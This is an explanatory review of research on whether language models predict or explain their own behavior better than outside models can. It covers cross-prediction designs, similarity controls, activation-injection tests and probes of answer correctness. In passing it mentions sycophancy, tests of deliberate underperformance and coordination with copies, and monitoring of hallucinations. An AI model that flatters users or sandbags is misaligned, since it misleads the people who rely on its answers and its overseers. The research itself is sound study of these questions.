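Guo and colleagues also copied activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text, from one prompt into another and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. This supports the idea that the model's explanation draws on some of the computation that produces its answer, at least when the answer depends on a simple hint.

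### Where the 2024 method failed

The successes in *Looking Inward* involved short replies. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a reply. The researchers suggest that a model can internally simulate a word or two, but not a whole review.

The results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, showed a different kind of failure. The researchers trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change an answer. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior at least as well, with 76.5% accuracy.

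The training also did not transfer to most other tests of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the trained models improved at predicting their own next tokens (words or parts of words), a task close to what they had practiced, but showed no consistent gains on the other tasks. They also did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves or at deliberately underperforming.

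### What makes an outside predictor fair?

An outside model can do worse than the target for reasons unrelated to privileged access. A fair comparison uses an outside model at least as skilled at the prediction task as the target, and gives both models the same evidence and equivalent prompts.

The outside model should see everything the target can consult, including the target's own earlier replies and written reasoning. *Looking Inward* uses a stricter definition of introspection, which gives the outside model all of the target's training data. The researchers could not do this in practice, so they gave the outside model examples of the target's behavior and assumed that these were roughly as useful as the training data.

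Equivalent prompts are harder to write than they seem. M2's questions asked what "you" would answer, although the right answers described M1. The researchers expected M2 to learn from tens of thousands of training examples that the questions were about M1, and their early experiments supported this. A model without that training will probably respond to the same question by predicting its own behavior, so its errors won't show how well it could have predicted the target. The tester therefore has to name the target or show the outside model how the target behaves.

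The form of the input can also favor the target. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Each question included the feature as a list of numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's internal format. A larger outside model, Llama-3.1-70B, needed an extra layer to convert these numbers into its own format. When that layer started from random values, the larger model's descriptions scored 63.9 out of 100. When the researchers first trained the layer to line up the two models' activations, the score rose to 74.1, close to the 76.2 that Llama-3.1-8B scored on its own features. Most of the larger model's original deficit therefore came from how it received the input.

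On activations taken from ordinary text, the same change raised the larger model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, still well below the 49.7 that Llama-3.1-8B scored about itself. However, the trained layer may still have lost information that the target could use.

Skill at learning another model's behavior is the hardest condition to check in advance, because a model may rank higher on general benchmarks and still be worse at it. The tester can measure it by having both models predict both targets.

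### How a two-by-two design separates skill from self-knowledge

Suppose two models, A and B, each predict their own behavior and the other's, with these accuracies:

| Predictor | A's behavior | B's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 52% |
| B | 62% | 70% |

A tester who studied only A's behavior would find a self-prediction advantage of −2 points and might conclude that A has no special knowledge of itself, while one who studied only B's behavior would find an advantage of +18 points. Both results reflect differences in skill as well as self-knowledge.

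To separate them, treat each accuracy as a sum of the predictor's skill, the target's predictability and a bonus when the predictor and target are the same model. The two self-predictions add up to 130. They contain each model's skill once, each target's predictability once, and two bonuses. The two cross-predictions add up to 114 and contain the same skills and predictabilities, but no bonus. The average bonus, or self-effect, is therefore:

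(60 + 70 − 62 − 52) / 2 = 8 points

In the same table, B outscores A by 2 points when predicting A and by 18 points when predicting B, so B is the better predictor by 10 points on average. A's advantage in predicting itself is the self-effect minus B's lead in skill (8 − 10 = −2), and B's is the self-effect plus that lead (8 + 10 = 18).

The two-by-two calculation removes differences in both the models' skill at prediction and how predictable they are. Comparing A's accuracy about itself with its accuracy about B would remove only the difference in skill. If B's replies were very repetitive, A might predict B more accurately than itself even if it had good self-knowledge.

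*Looking Inward* reports how accurately Llama 70B and GPT-4o predicted themselves and each other. Llama scored 48.5% about itself and 36.6% about GPT-4o, while GPT-4o scored 49.4% about itself and 31.8% about Llama. The self-effect, meaning the average gain in accuracy when a model predicts itself rather than the other, is just under 15 points. Averaged over both targets, Llama was about 2 points more accurate than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's stronger general abilities did not make it a better predictor.

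The same reasoning applies to the sycophancy result. Llama trailed GPT-4o by 2 points in predicting Llama's sycophancy, just as A trails B. Llama could still have a positive self-effect if GPT-4o is better at predicting sycophancy in any model. Checking this also requires both models' accuracies in predicting GPT-4o's sycophancy.

The formula gives the average self-effect of the two models but cannot show how much belongs to each. The invented numbers would fit equally well if A had no self-effect, B had one of 16 points, and B were only 2 points more skilled. Adding a third model solves this problem, because the models' predictions about one another then provide enough information to estimate each model's skill and predictability separately. The formula also assumes that skill, predictability and self-effect add together, which becomes doubtful near 0% or 100%, where a real self-effect has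 little room to show.

A positive self-effect is also a weaker finding than privileged access. B predicts A better than A predicts itself, so an overseer who wants accurate predictions of A should ask B. The self-effect shows that each model predicts itself better than its general skill would suggest, but the cause could be self-knowledge or the predictor's resemblance to the target.

### What happens without training on the target's behavior?

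Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models that had received no extra training in self-prediction. Their benchmark from March 2026, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word in the reply the model is about to give
- predicting the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step
- identifying which of several similarly worded prompts produced a reply
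- writing clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the same model then has to guess

Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no real advantage, a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time (p = 0.021), but the p-value does not measure the size of the advantage. Some tasks also left little room for an advantage, since nearly every model scored above 90% at guessing the secret word.

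The outside models had less information about the target than M2 did in the 2024 experiment, because they were not trained on the target's behavior. The wording of the prompts is also a concern. For instance, the word-prediction prompt refers to a word that "you will output", so an outside model would be predicting its own output if it received this wording unchanged.

The choice of baseline also matters. The paper's text describes it as the average of all the other models, but the caption of the main figure describes it as the average of the best-scoring ones. Suppose a target predicts itself at 60% and three outside models predict it at 64%, 55% and 49%. The target beats their average of 56% but not the best of them. If every model takes a turn as predictor and target, comparing overall averages cancels differences in skill, as the two-by-two design does. The result can then support a self-effect,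 but a claim of privileged access requires the target to beat the strongest outside predictor.

Naphade and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after thinking through a dilemma were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. They treat this as proof that the model has access to its longer-term behavior. But their measure heavily penalizes confident errors, so a prompt that merely made the model's answers less extreme could produce much of the improvement. Forecasts from an outside model would help distinguish these explanations.

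### Are a model's explanations of itself better than another model's?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations instead of direct predictions. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient's symptoms, and asked each to make a yes-or-no decision and explain it. A separate predictor model then guessed how the first model would decide a similar case that differed in one or two details. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

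Their score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it gains 6 of the 20 points still available and scores 30%. Across the 18 models, self-explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

To see whether the source of an explanation mattered, the researchers replaced it with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. They also used predictors from outside both families. The models' own explanations did better in all five families:

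| Family of the model being predicted | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | +4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | +2.7 |

The interval around each difference excludes zero. A family that simply wrote better explanations would have an advantage in explaining itself, but its explanations would also help predictors understand other families. Writing skill alone therefore does not easily explain why all five families have an advantage. The advantage is small, however. Explanations from other families provided roughly 90% of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictors did not depend on which family wrote the explanation.

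Some models reason before answering and could draw on that reasoning when they explained themselves, but the outside models could not see it. Gemma 3 models do not produce such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, the smallest of the five. The interval, 0.9 to 2.6, excludes zero, which suggests that access to written reasoning does not fully explain the advantage.

This design also requires less of the outside model than cross-prediction does. In the replacement explanation, the outside model explained its own decision, which happened to match the target's, without studying how the target decides or trying to explain it. The results show that self-explanations contain some model-specific information, but a trained observer might be able to supply it too.

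### Why did the same two models give opposite results?

Two studies that trained outside observers directly, using Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, reached different conclusions. In one task from the earlier study, by Li and colleagues, the target answered a multiple-choice question with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A". The trained model then had to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer and, if so, to what. The task uses only text, so the outside model does not have to interpret another network's activations.

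After training, Qwen correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and what the new answer would be 83.4% of the time. Llama, trained to explain Qwen, did so 58.1% of the time, and Qwen without this training did so 8.9% of the time. Part of the gap could come from naming the new answer, which depends on what Qwen knows about the exam subject. But Qwen also did better on the simpler judgment of whether its answer would change, scoring 87.0 to Llama's 70.5 on a measure that balances both types of error. Qwen might also have led because it learns better than Llama, so Li and colleagues ran the test with Llama as the target too. They conclude that training a model to explain itself generally works better than training another model to explain it.

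The later study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), used a much wider range of behavior. An investigator model searched replies to real user prompts for something unexpected, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 replies. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the error.

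Each experiment became a yes-or-no claim that a particular edit would change the behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The predictor read the original conversation, including the target's reply, and judged the claim.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama on claims about themselves and on claims about each other, with 23,944 examples in each case. They tested the models on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. For both targets, the cross-trained model matched the self-trained model. Because the design includes all four combinations of predictor and target, a difference in skill between Qwen and Llama cannot easily explain the tie.

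All four trained models also matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that read the same conversations without any training on either target. This suggests that a careful reader could judge many of the claims from the conversation, leaving less for self-knowledge to add. However, we do not know how high a perfect predictor could score, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

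The selection of claims may have worked in the same direction. The researchers filtered out unstable behavior, such as a story's hero changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a trivial edit. That is reasonable for a test of explanations, since such changes may have no describable cause. But if a model predicts itself by internally simulating its reply, it might have its greatest advantage over an outsider on arbitrary details like these. The test would also be more sensitive if it scored the models only on claims where Qwen and Llama behave differently.

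Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile and appear only in some settings, which would fit the failure on sycophancy in 2024. Alternatively, they suggest that a model may have to learn general patterns in the target's behavior before it can add anything from its own internal states. Those patterns are simple when every question involves a hint, so a self-prediction advantage could appear quickly. With thousands of different behaviors, both models might still be learning the patterns when training ends.

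Changes in the target during training are a less likely cause, because Qwen's predictions did not become more accurate in a separate run where the researchers added a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues found a similar penalty necessary.

Testers could separate the two possibilities by starting with the hint task, gradually adding other kinds of behavior, and varying the number of training examples. If broader tasks only delay the advantage, it should return with more training. If it stays absent no matter how much the models are trained, the result on hints probably does not extend to the varied behavior that users encounter.

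## Does a self-prediction advantage reflect self-knowledge or similarity?

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model. If models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, each will tend to predict itself best even without privileged access. The two-by-two design cannot remove this effect, because the self-effect it measures includes any advantage a predictor gets from resembling its target.

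Suppose a model, Alder, predicts which of two replies it would give by picking the one that its training has made sound better, without using any information about its own behavior. Its picks match its own replies 78% of the time, because the same training shaped both. They match the replies of Birch, a sister model trained on nearly the same text, 75% of the time, and those of Cedar, an unrelated model, only 55% of the time. Alder's self-advantage is therefore 23 points when measured against Cedar but only 3 when measured against Birch.

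Real models show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues trained models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77.0 versus 76.2), while the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. On activations from ordinary text, the predecessor scored 49.3, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7, and Qwen scored 21.1. Part of Qwen's deficit may come from the extra layer it needed to read Llama's activations.

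The same doubt applies to the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations. They compared self-explanations only with explanations from models in other families, so an explanation from a closely related model might have worked just as well.

### Comparing answers about language with probabilities

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tests this objection most directly. It covers 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. None was specially trained to predict itself.

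The self-fact in their grammar experiment is which of two sentences a model finds more probable. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words, and researchers can read these probabilities from an open model without asking it anything. For example, a model might prefer "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" to the same sentence with "is". The direct measure of this preference is:

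log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model a question such as which of two sentences was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers. They compared the log probabilities of the two answers and averaged over both orders of the sentences, so that a bias toward "1" would cancel out.

If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its prompted scores should correlate with its direct scores across sentence pairs. The researchers compared each model's prompted scores with its own direct scores and with those of every other model. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of even a very similar model.

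The experiment used 1,048 sentence pairs and eight wordings of the question. The main analysis kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since pairs that every model gets right cannot show differences between models. All the models did better than chance by both methods, so they understood the questions to some degree. But their answers correlated only weakly with their probabilities, never above 0.25, even within a single model.

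Song and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. First, they ranked pairs of models by how closely the two were related: a model paired with itself, then versions of a model trained from different random seeds (which fix random choices in training, such as the order of the data), then a base model and its instruction-trained version, then other members of the same family, and finally unrelated models. Second, they calculated the correlation between two models' direct scores, which can be done without knowing how developers made the models.

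In the ranking by relationship, only unrelated pairs differed significantly from self-pairs, with correlations about 0.03 lower. A model's answers also fit another model's probabilities better when the two models' direct scores were more alike. Once a regression accounted for that similarity, self-pairs had no advantage, and unrelated models and more distant relatives were about 0.05 higher than self-pairs. An analysis of only the largest models also found no self-advantage.

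In a further experiment, models had to say which of two words better continues a text. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. The nonsense sentences and random strings have no right answer, so one model's answers and another's probabilities cannot agree merely because both are correct. None of the four sets showed a self-advantage.

The wording of the questions weakens the null result for grammar. Five of the eight wordings are about English, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and only three are about what the model itself would produce. Even a model with good access to its own probabilities need not use them to answer a question about English. The main correlations average over all eight wordings, so they would dilute an advantage that appeared only in the three about the model.

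The researchers also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, a 2026 paper, describes the null result as applying to "some (smaller) models". "Smaller" is reasonable compared with the largest commercial systems, although the tests included a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

### How to draw the similarity curve

A tester can apply the same logic to any behavior that varies between models:

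1. Measure the behavior in the target and in several other models, including close relatives.
2. Correlate each model's behavior with the target's behavior to get its similarity to the target.
3. Correlate each model's behavior with the target's answers about itself.
4. Plot how well the answers fit each model against that model's similarity, and fit a line through the points for the other models.
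5. Extend the line to a similarity of 1 and check whether the target's own point lies above it.

Here are invented results for Alder:

| Model | Similarity to Alder's behavior | Correlation with Alder's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, an unrelated model | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A distant relative | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Birch | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Alder trained from another seed | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The line through these points is 0.04 + 0.4 × similarity, which gives 0.44 for Alder itself. If Alder's answers correlate with its own behavior at 0.44, they fit Alder much better than Cedar, but no better than similarity predicts. If the correlation is 0.54, similarity does not explain the extra 0.10. One target gives only one point to compare with the line, so the tester should repeat the exercise with each model as the target and average the gaps.

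The result depends on the assumed shape of the line. Without the version from another seed, the tester would have to extend the line from 0.80 to 1. If the true curve flattens over that range, a straight line will overshoot and hide a real self-advantage. If the curve steepens, the line will fall short and show a self-advantage that doesn't exist. The regression in the language study may have overshot, since after adjusting for similarity it found, for no obvious reason, that models' answers fit their own probabilities worse than those of unrelated models.

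Near-copies of a model are the most demanding comparison because they differ so little from it. Two models that differ only in their random seed share an architecture, a training method and training text. General knowledge of language or of AI models should help predict both equally well, so only information tied to one particular set of weights could make a model better at predicting itself than its near-copy.

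OLMo was the only family in the study with versions trained on the same data in different orders. At each of two sizes, Song and colleagues compared three of these versions and a final model with averaged weights. Across six sets of items, the self-advantage ranged from −0.011 to +0.008 and was never statistically significant. This is the study's strongest evidence because it does not depend on the shape of a line, though any self-advantage between models this similar could only be small.

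### What can a third party find out at the same cost?

Whether a model has privileged access depends on which outsiders the tester compares it with. In a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Song and colleagues gave the definition they illustrated with the thermometer. It limits the comparison to outsiders who use no more computation than the model and have no special knowledge of the situation, and it requires the model's own process to be more reliable than anything they could do.

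The condition on computation excludes a model that infers its own state by reading text it has written, since an outsider can prompt the model and read the text with no more computation. A model can qualify by reading a state from its own activations if an outsider would need a computationally intensive analysis of the network to learn the same thing. The process does not have to be perfectly reliable.

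Taken literally, the definition would count nothing as introspection, because an outsider who runs an exact copy of the model can reproduce any self-report with the same compute. The phrase about special knowledge may exclude that case. A version trained from another seed is harder to exclude, and if it predicts the model equally well with the same compute, the model fails the test.

In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of the target models' measured records than the targets did. It probably needed more computation than these smaller models, so its better performance would not rule out introspection in them under this definition. The finding that models predicted themselves no better from their own record than from another model's is stronger evidence against introspection.

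The definition is a response to Comșa and Shanahan's proposal that an accurate self-report counts as introspection if the internal state it describes helped cause it. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then used the sentence to judge whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each next token, was high or low.

Song and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

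The researchers then took sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures and compared three conditions:

- **Self-reflection:** a model writes a sentence and then judges its own temperature.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model receives the original request and the finished sentence, and judges the temperature of whichever model wrote it.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model makes that judgment from the same information.

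If writing the sentence gives a model extra information, self-reflection should beat within-model prediction. If being the same model helps, within-model prediction should beat across-model prediction. Neither advantage appeared, and accuracy was no better than guessing.

A tie at chance shows that the reports are uninformative, but it is weak evidence about what a model could learn from its internal states in a task it can do. Temperature is also especially hard for a model to report about itself, because it changes how the system samples from the network's output after the network has computed it. A model could detect temperature only indirectly, for example from words in its sentence to which it assigns low probability.

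### Is access to one's own abstractions enough?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reads the similarity results more favorably, arguing that models do predict themselves better than they predict others because each has privileged access to the abstractions it learned in training. Suppose Alder has learned to base its replies on unusual categories of request. It can use the same categories to predict its replies, while Cedar would have to work them out from examples.

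Lindsey calls this self-modeling and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states. Self-modeling is a real ability and could make a model useful for predicting its own behavior. But a version of Alder trained from another seed would probably have learned nearly the same abstractions, so this argument supports privileged access only when Alder is compared with dissimilar outsiders.

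Lindsey tested for introspection in his narrower sense by changing models' activations directly. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when he used the best layer and strength.

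*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats this as a demonstration of privileged access. Similarity cannot explain the result, because even an exact copy that read the same prompt would not have the injected pattern in its activations.

### Why privileged access may not be sufficient

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the model's own internal states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a network's activations exceeded a threshold. It could detect injections that no reader of the text could see, but it would only be checking a number against a limit.

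Researchers have found that some supposed tests of introspection do not require privileged access. In one design, experimenters calculate a label from the model's activations for each input, show the model some labeled examples and ask it to label new inputs. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well as the model or better, so success on this test does not require access to those activations.

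One test asked a model how strongly it held a fact it had learned when the prompt contradicted that fact. Gemma-3-27B chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A third-party classifier, which needs far less computation than the model and saw only two names from the item, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 57% of the time.

Aoki and colleagues removed clues of this kind by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and tried to raise the score without knowing how it was calculated. The four models showed only small and inconsistent effects. This experiment tests whether models can control their internal states, so models might still be able to report states they cannot change.

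Lindsey's injection test does require privileged access, but Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. If every trial is either normal or injected, a model can succeed by noticing that something is unusual, without recognizing that someone changed its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that used only the prompt to push the model toward a concept, with sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about rivers."

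The researchers tested four open models (two Llama, one Qwen and one Gemma). When the only possible answers were "injected" and "not injected", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B detected some injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers described all three kinds of trial and offered three answers, no model reliably distinguished a changed prompt from changed activations.

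The model could see the sentences about rivers, so it could have recognized those trials just by reading. Its failure could mean that it handled the three-way instructions badly, and its answers did vary with the wording of the prompt. The researchers also could not test the Claude models, because outsiders have no access to their activations. Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain his results, and acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate second-order representations. The two papers therefore disagree more about whether to call this ability introspective awareness than about the evidence.

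### Which claim does a paired test need?

If a model states its error rates correctly and skips the questions it would probably get wrong, its self-knowledge is useful whatever process produced it. A paired test therefore does not need to establish second-order computation. Singh and colleagues argue that doing so requires evidence about the network's internal mechanisms as well as its behavior, and a paired test measures only behavior.

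A tester who claims privileged access should compare the model with near-copies and with cheap predictors that see only the input.

In most paired tests, the important claim is that a model's self-knowledge is specific to that model. Similarity can mislead here too, because an answer that fits Alder may fit its whole family. The tester should therefore choose items on which closely related models behave differently. Suppose Alder abandons 40% of its correct chemistry answers when a user objects, while Birch abandons 15%. If both predict 25%, their answers may describe the family but not either model. If each predicts its own rate, and Alder asks for a second opinion more often than Birch does, their similarity cannot explain why their predictions and requests differ. That would be evidence of specific self-knowledge even if an outsider who had studied both models could predict the same rates.

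## Can these controls hide self-knowledge that exists?

Each control so far subtracts what another source can supply, such as a stereotype of AI assistants or another model's prediction. It therefore also subtracts any self-knowledge that overlaps with that source. This can happen when models succeed and fail on the same questions, when a fact about the model is true of every AI assistant, or when the model has to reason to arrive at the fact.

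### When another model's state stands in for the target's

Suppose the models Alder and Cedar each have an internal signal of whether they are about to answer a question correctly. On questions that both get right or both get wrong, Cedar's signal predicts Alder's result as well as Alder's own signal does. If most of the test consists of such questions, the tester will find almost no self-advantage, even though both models have private information.

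Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for this effect in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations (hidden states) as input, to predict which of a target model's answers would be correct. The activations came from the end of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. One probe used the target's own activations, and others used those of a different model given the same question.

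The score is the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random question the target gets right above a random question the target gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

On the full factual test sets, Gemma was the only model whose own states predicted it better than any other model's states did, and its lead was about 0.02. In mathematics, no model's own states had this advantage. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models, so its lead probably came from better information about the questions rather than about itself.

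The target and the outside model were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own states now had a statistically significant lead in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In mathematics there was still no lead.

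The paper puts the factual lead at about 5%, which is a share of the room left for improvement:

(self AUC − best outside AUC) / (1 − best outside AUC)

The lead in AUC is smaller. In a version of the analysis that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the remaining room. This implies that the best outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53, compared with about 0.75 for Gemma's own on the full test set. Llama's lead of 0.018, or 3.5%, implies scores of about 0.49 and 0.50. So even the winning probes were close to chance on these questions. On Mintaka, three of the four models no longer had a significant lead.

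### Does choosing disagreements handicap the outside probe?

Suppose Alder and Cedar answer the same 100 questions:

| | Cedar right | Cedar wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alder right | 50 | 10 |
| Alder wrong | 10 | 30 |

An outside probe reads Cedar's result perfectly from Cedar's states and predicts the same result for Alder. It is right on the 80 of 100 questions where the two results match and wrong on the 20 where they differ. Random guessing would get about 10 of those 20 right. So a probe with no information about Alder can do better on the disagreements than one that is informative on the full test.

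Real probes combine many signals, so their handicap would be milder. But any information in Cedar's states about Cedar's own success helps the probe during training, when the models mostly agree, and hurts it on the cases where they disagree. Even a mild handicap matters when the leads are as small as 0.015 to 0.034.

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions to avoid a related problem. If they had trained new probes on the disagreements alone, the outside probe could have learned to predict the opposite of the outside model's result. Training on all the questions stops the outside probe from benefiting from the selection, but it does not remove the penalty.

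They also considered whether the disagreements favor self-probes just because those questions are harder. They reply that difficulty should lower scores on all probes alike, but scores on the outside probes fell further. The handicap would also cause this larger drop, so their reply does not rule out the handicap.

The null result in mathematics is better evidence, because the researchers selected those questions in the same way. If choosing disagreements were enough to produce a lead, there should be one in mathematics too. However, the handicap arises only if the outside model's states carry information about its own success. A model may already have retrieved the answer, or failed to, by the end of a factual question, but at the end of a math problem it still has to write out a solution, and its states may contain little information about whether it will succeed. There could then be neither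 private information nor a handicap in mathematics. The factual lead grows in the deeper layers, which fits retrieval from memory, but the handicap would grow there for the same reason.

The GSM1K result is imprecise because that dataset had only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models, while MATH, the other mathematical dataset, had at least 2,519.

Still, the handicap cannot easily explain the whole finding. It arises only if an outside model's states track that model's own successes on questions where the target fails. So even if the handicap produced the leads, some of these models would still carry information about their own results. Part of this information might only reflect strength in certain topics, which an observer could learn from the model's record. The experiment is therefore better evidence that model-specific signals exist for factual recall than of how large they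 are or which models have them.

A tester can avoid the handicap by splitting the questions by Cedar's result instead of by disagreement. Among the 60 questions that Cedar gets right, Alder gets 50 right and 10 wrong. Cedar's result is the same throughout this group, so tracking it neither helps nor hurts a probe. The tester then checks whether Alder's states separate the 50 from the 10 better than Cedar's states do, and repeats the comparison on the 40 questions that Cedar gets wrong.

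In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) compared two models without handicapping either. The models had the same architecture but different training text, and the researchers trained each to estimate the probability that it knew an answer. On questions that only one model got right, each model gave higher estimates when it was the one that was right. Shared difficulty cannot explain this, because it would push both models' estimates in the same direction.

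The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. In one case, the model predicted the other's results about as well as the other model predicted its own. In the other case, it did worse. So the estimates were specific to each model, but the evidence for privileged access was mixed.

### Why outside predictors had seemed to do as well

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had concluded that models have little privileged information about whether they are right. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the target's answer. These are the AUC scores:

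| Predictor | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, answer shown | Llama's results, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues base their main comparison on accuracy, which can hardly distinguish the predictors when they see only the question. Qwen predicted its own results with 83.1% accuracy, and Llama predicted Qwen's with 82.8%. But Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would score about as well on accuracy, though not on AUC.

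Applying the two-by-two formula to the AUC scores gives a self-effect of about +0.01 with the question only and −0.02 with the answer shown. Two pairs of smaller models also have slightly positive self-effects with the question only (+0.009 and +0.005), and the only smaller pair tested the same way with the answer shown has a negative one (−0.014). The scores have no uncertainty intervals, so differences this small could be due to chance. They still suggest that the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions do, since the probes in *Masked by Consensus* were also given only the question.

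Showing the predictor the answer makes the task more like grading, because a predictor that knows the subject can check the answer regardless of which model wrote it. The target may even be at a disadvantage, since the false belief that led it to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right to the target.

Studies of hallucination (false statements by a model) have this feature too, because the observer reads text that the model has already written. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes applied to another model's text usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUC of their scores on their own model's text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) found that an outside model's states could be used to locate the start of a false passage at least as well as the states of the model that wrote it, even when the outside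 model was smaller.

These results matter for monitoring, but they don't show that the writer lacks private information. In the hallucination study, a gap of 0.02 to 0.04 counts as good transfer between models, but it is as large as most of the advantages that Ashuach and colleagues treat as evidence of privileged knowledge.

Masking may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models on a public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% expected by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. As agreement rises, another model becomes a better stand-in for the target, and fewer questions can tell the two apart.

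### Facts that are true of every assistant

Suppose AI assistants can remember earlier conversations only if their developers add a memory feature, and Alder has no such feature. A user writes, "As I told you yesterday, my sister is visiting." Alder replies that it cannot see yesterday's conversation and asks for the details. Alder has stated a fact about itself and acted on it, but this would not count as self-knowledge under the controls, because Alder would say the same about assistants in general and Cedar would predict Alder's reply correctly in a cross-prediction test.

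Alder could also have known this fact without applying it. Its training text might describe the limits of assistants in detail, and Alder might still answer the user as a human friend would, with "Yes, how is her visit going?" Alder would then lack self-location, which is knowing that one is the model or kind of model that a fact describes.

Comparing Alder with other assistants cannot reveal self-location when the fact is true of all of them, so the tester should compare it with a subject for which the fact is false, such as a human friend. The tester can ask Alder to write the friend's reply to the same message. If Alder writes as if the friend remembers yesterday's conversation but says in its own voice that it can't see it, it has distinguished its own situation from the friend's. If it replies as if it remembers in both cases, it may know the fact without applying it to itself.

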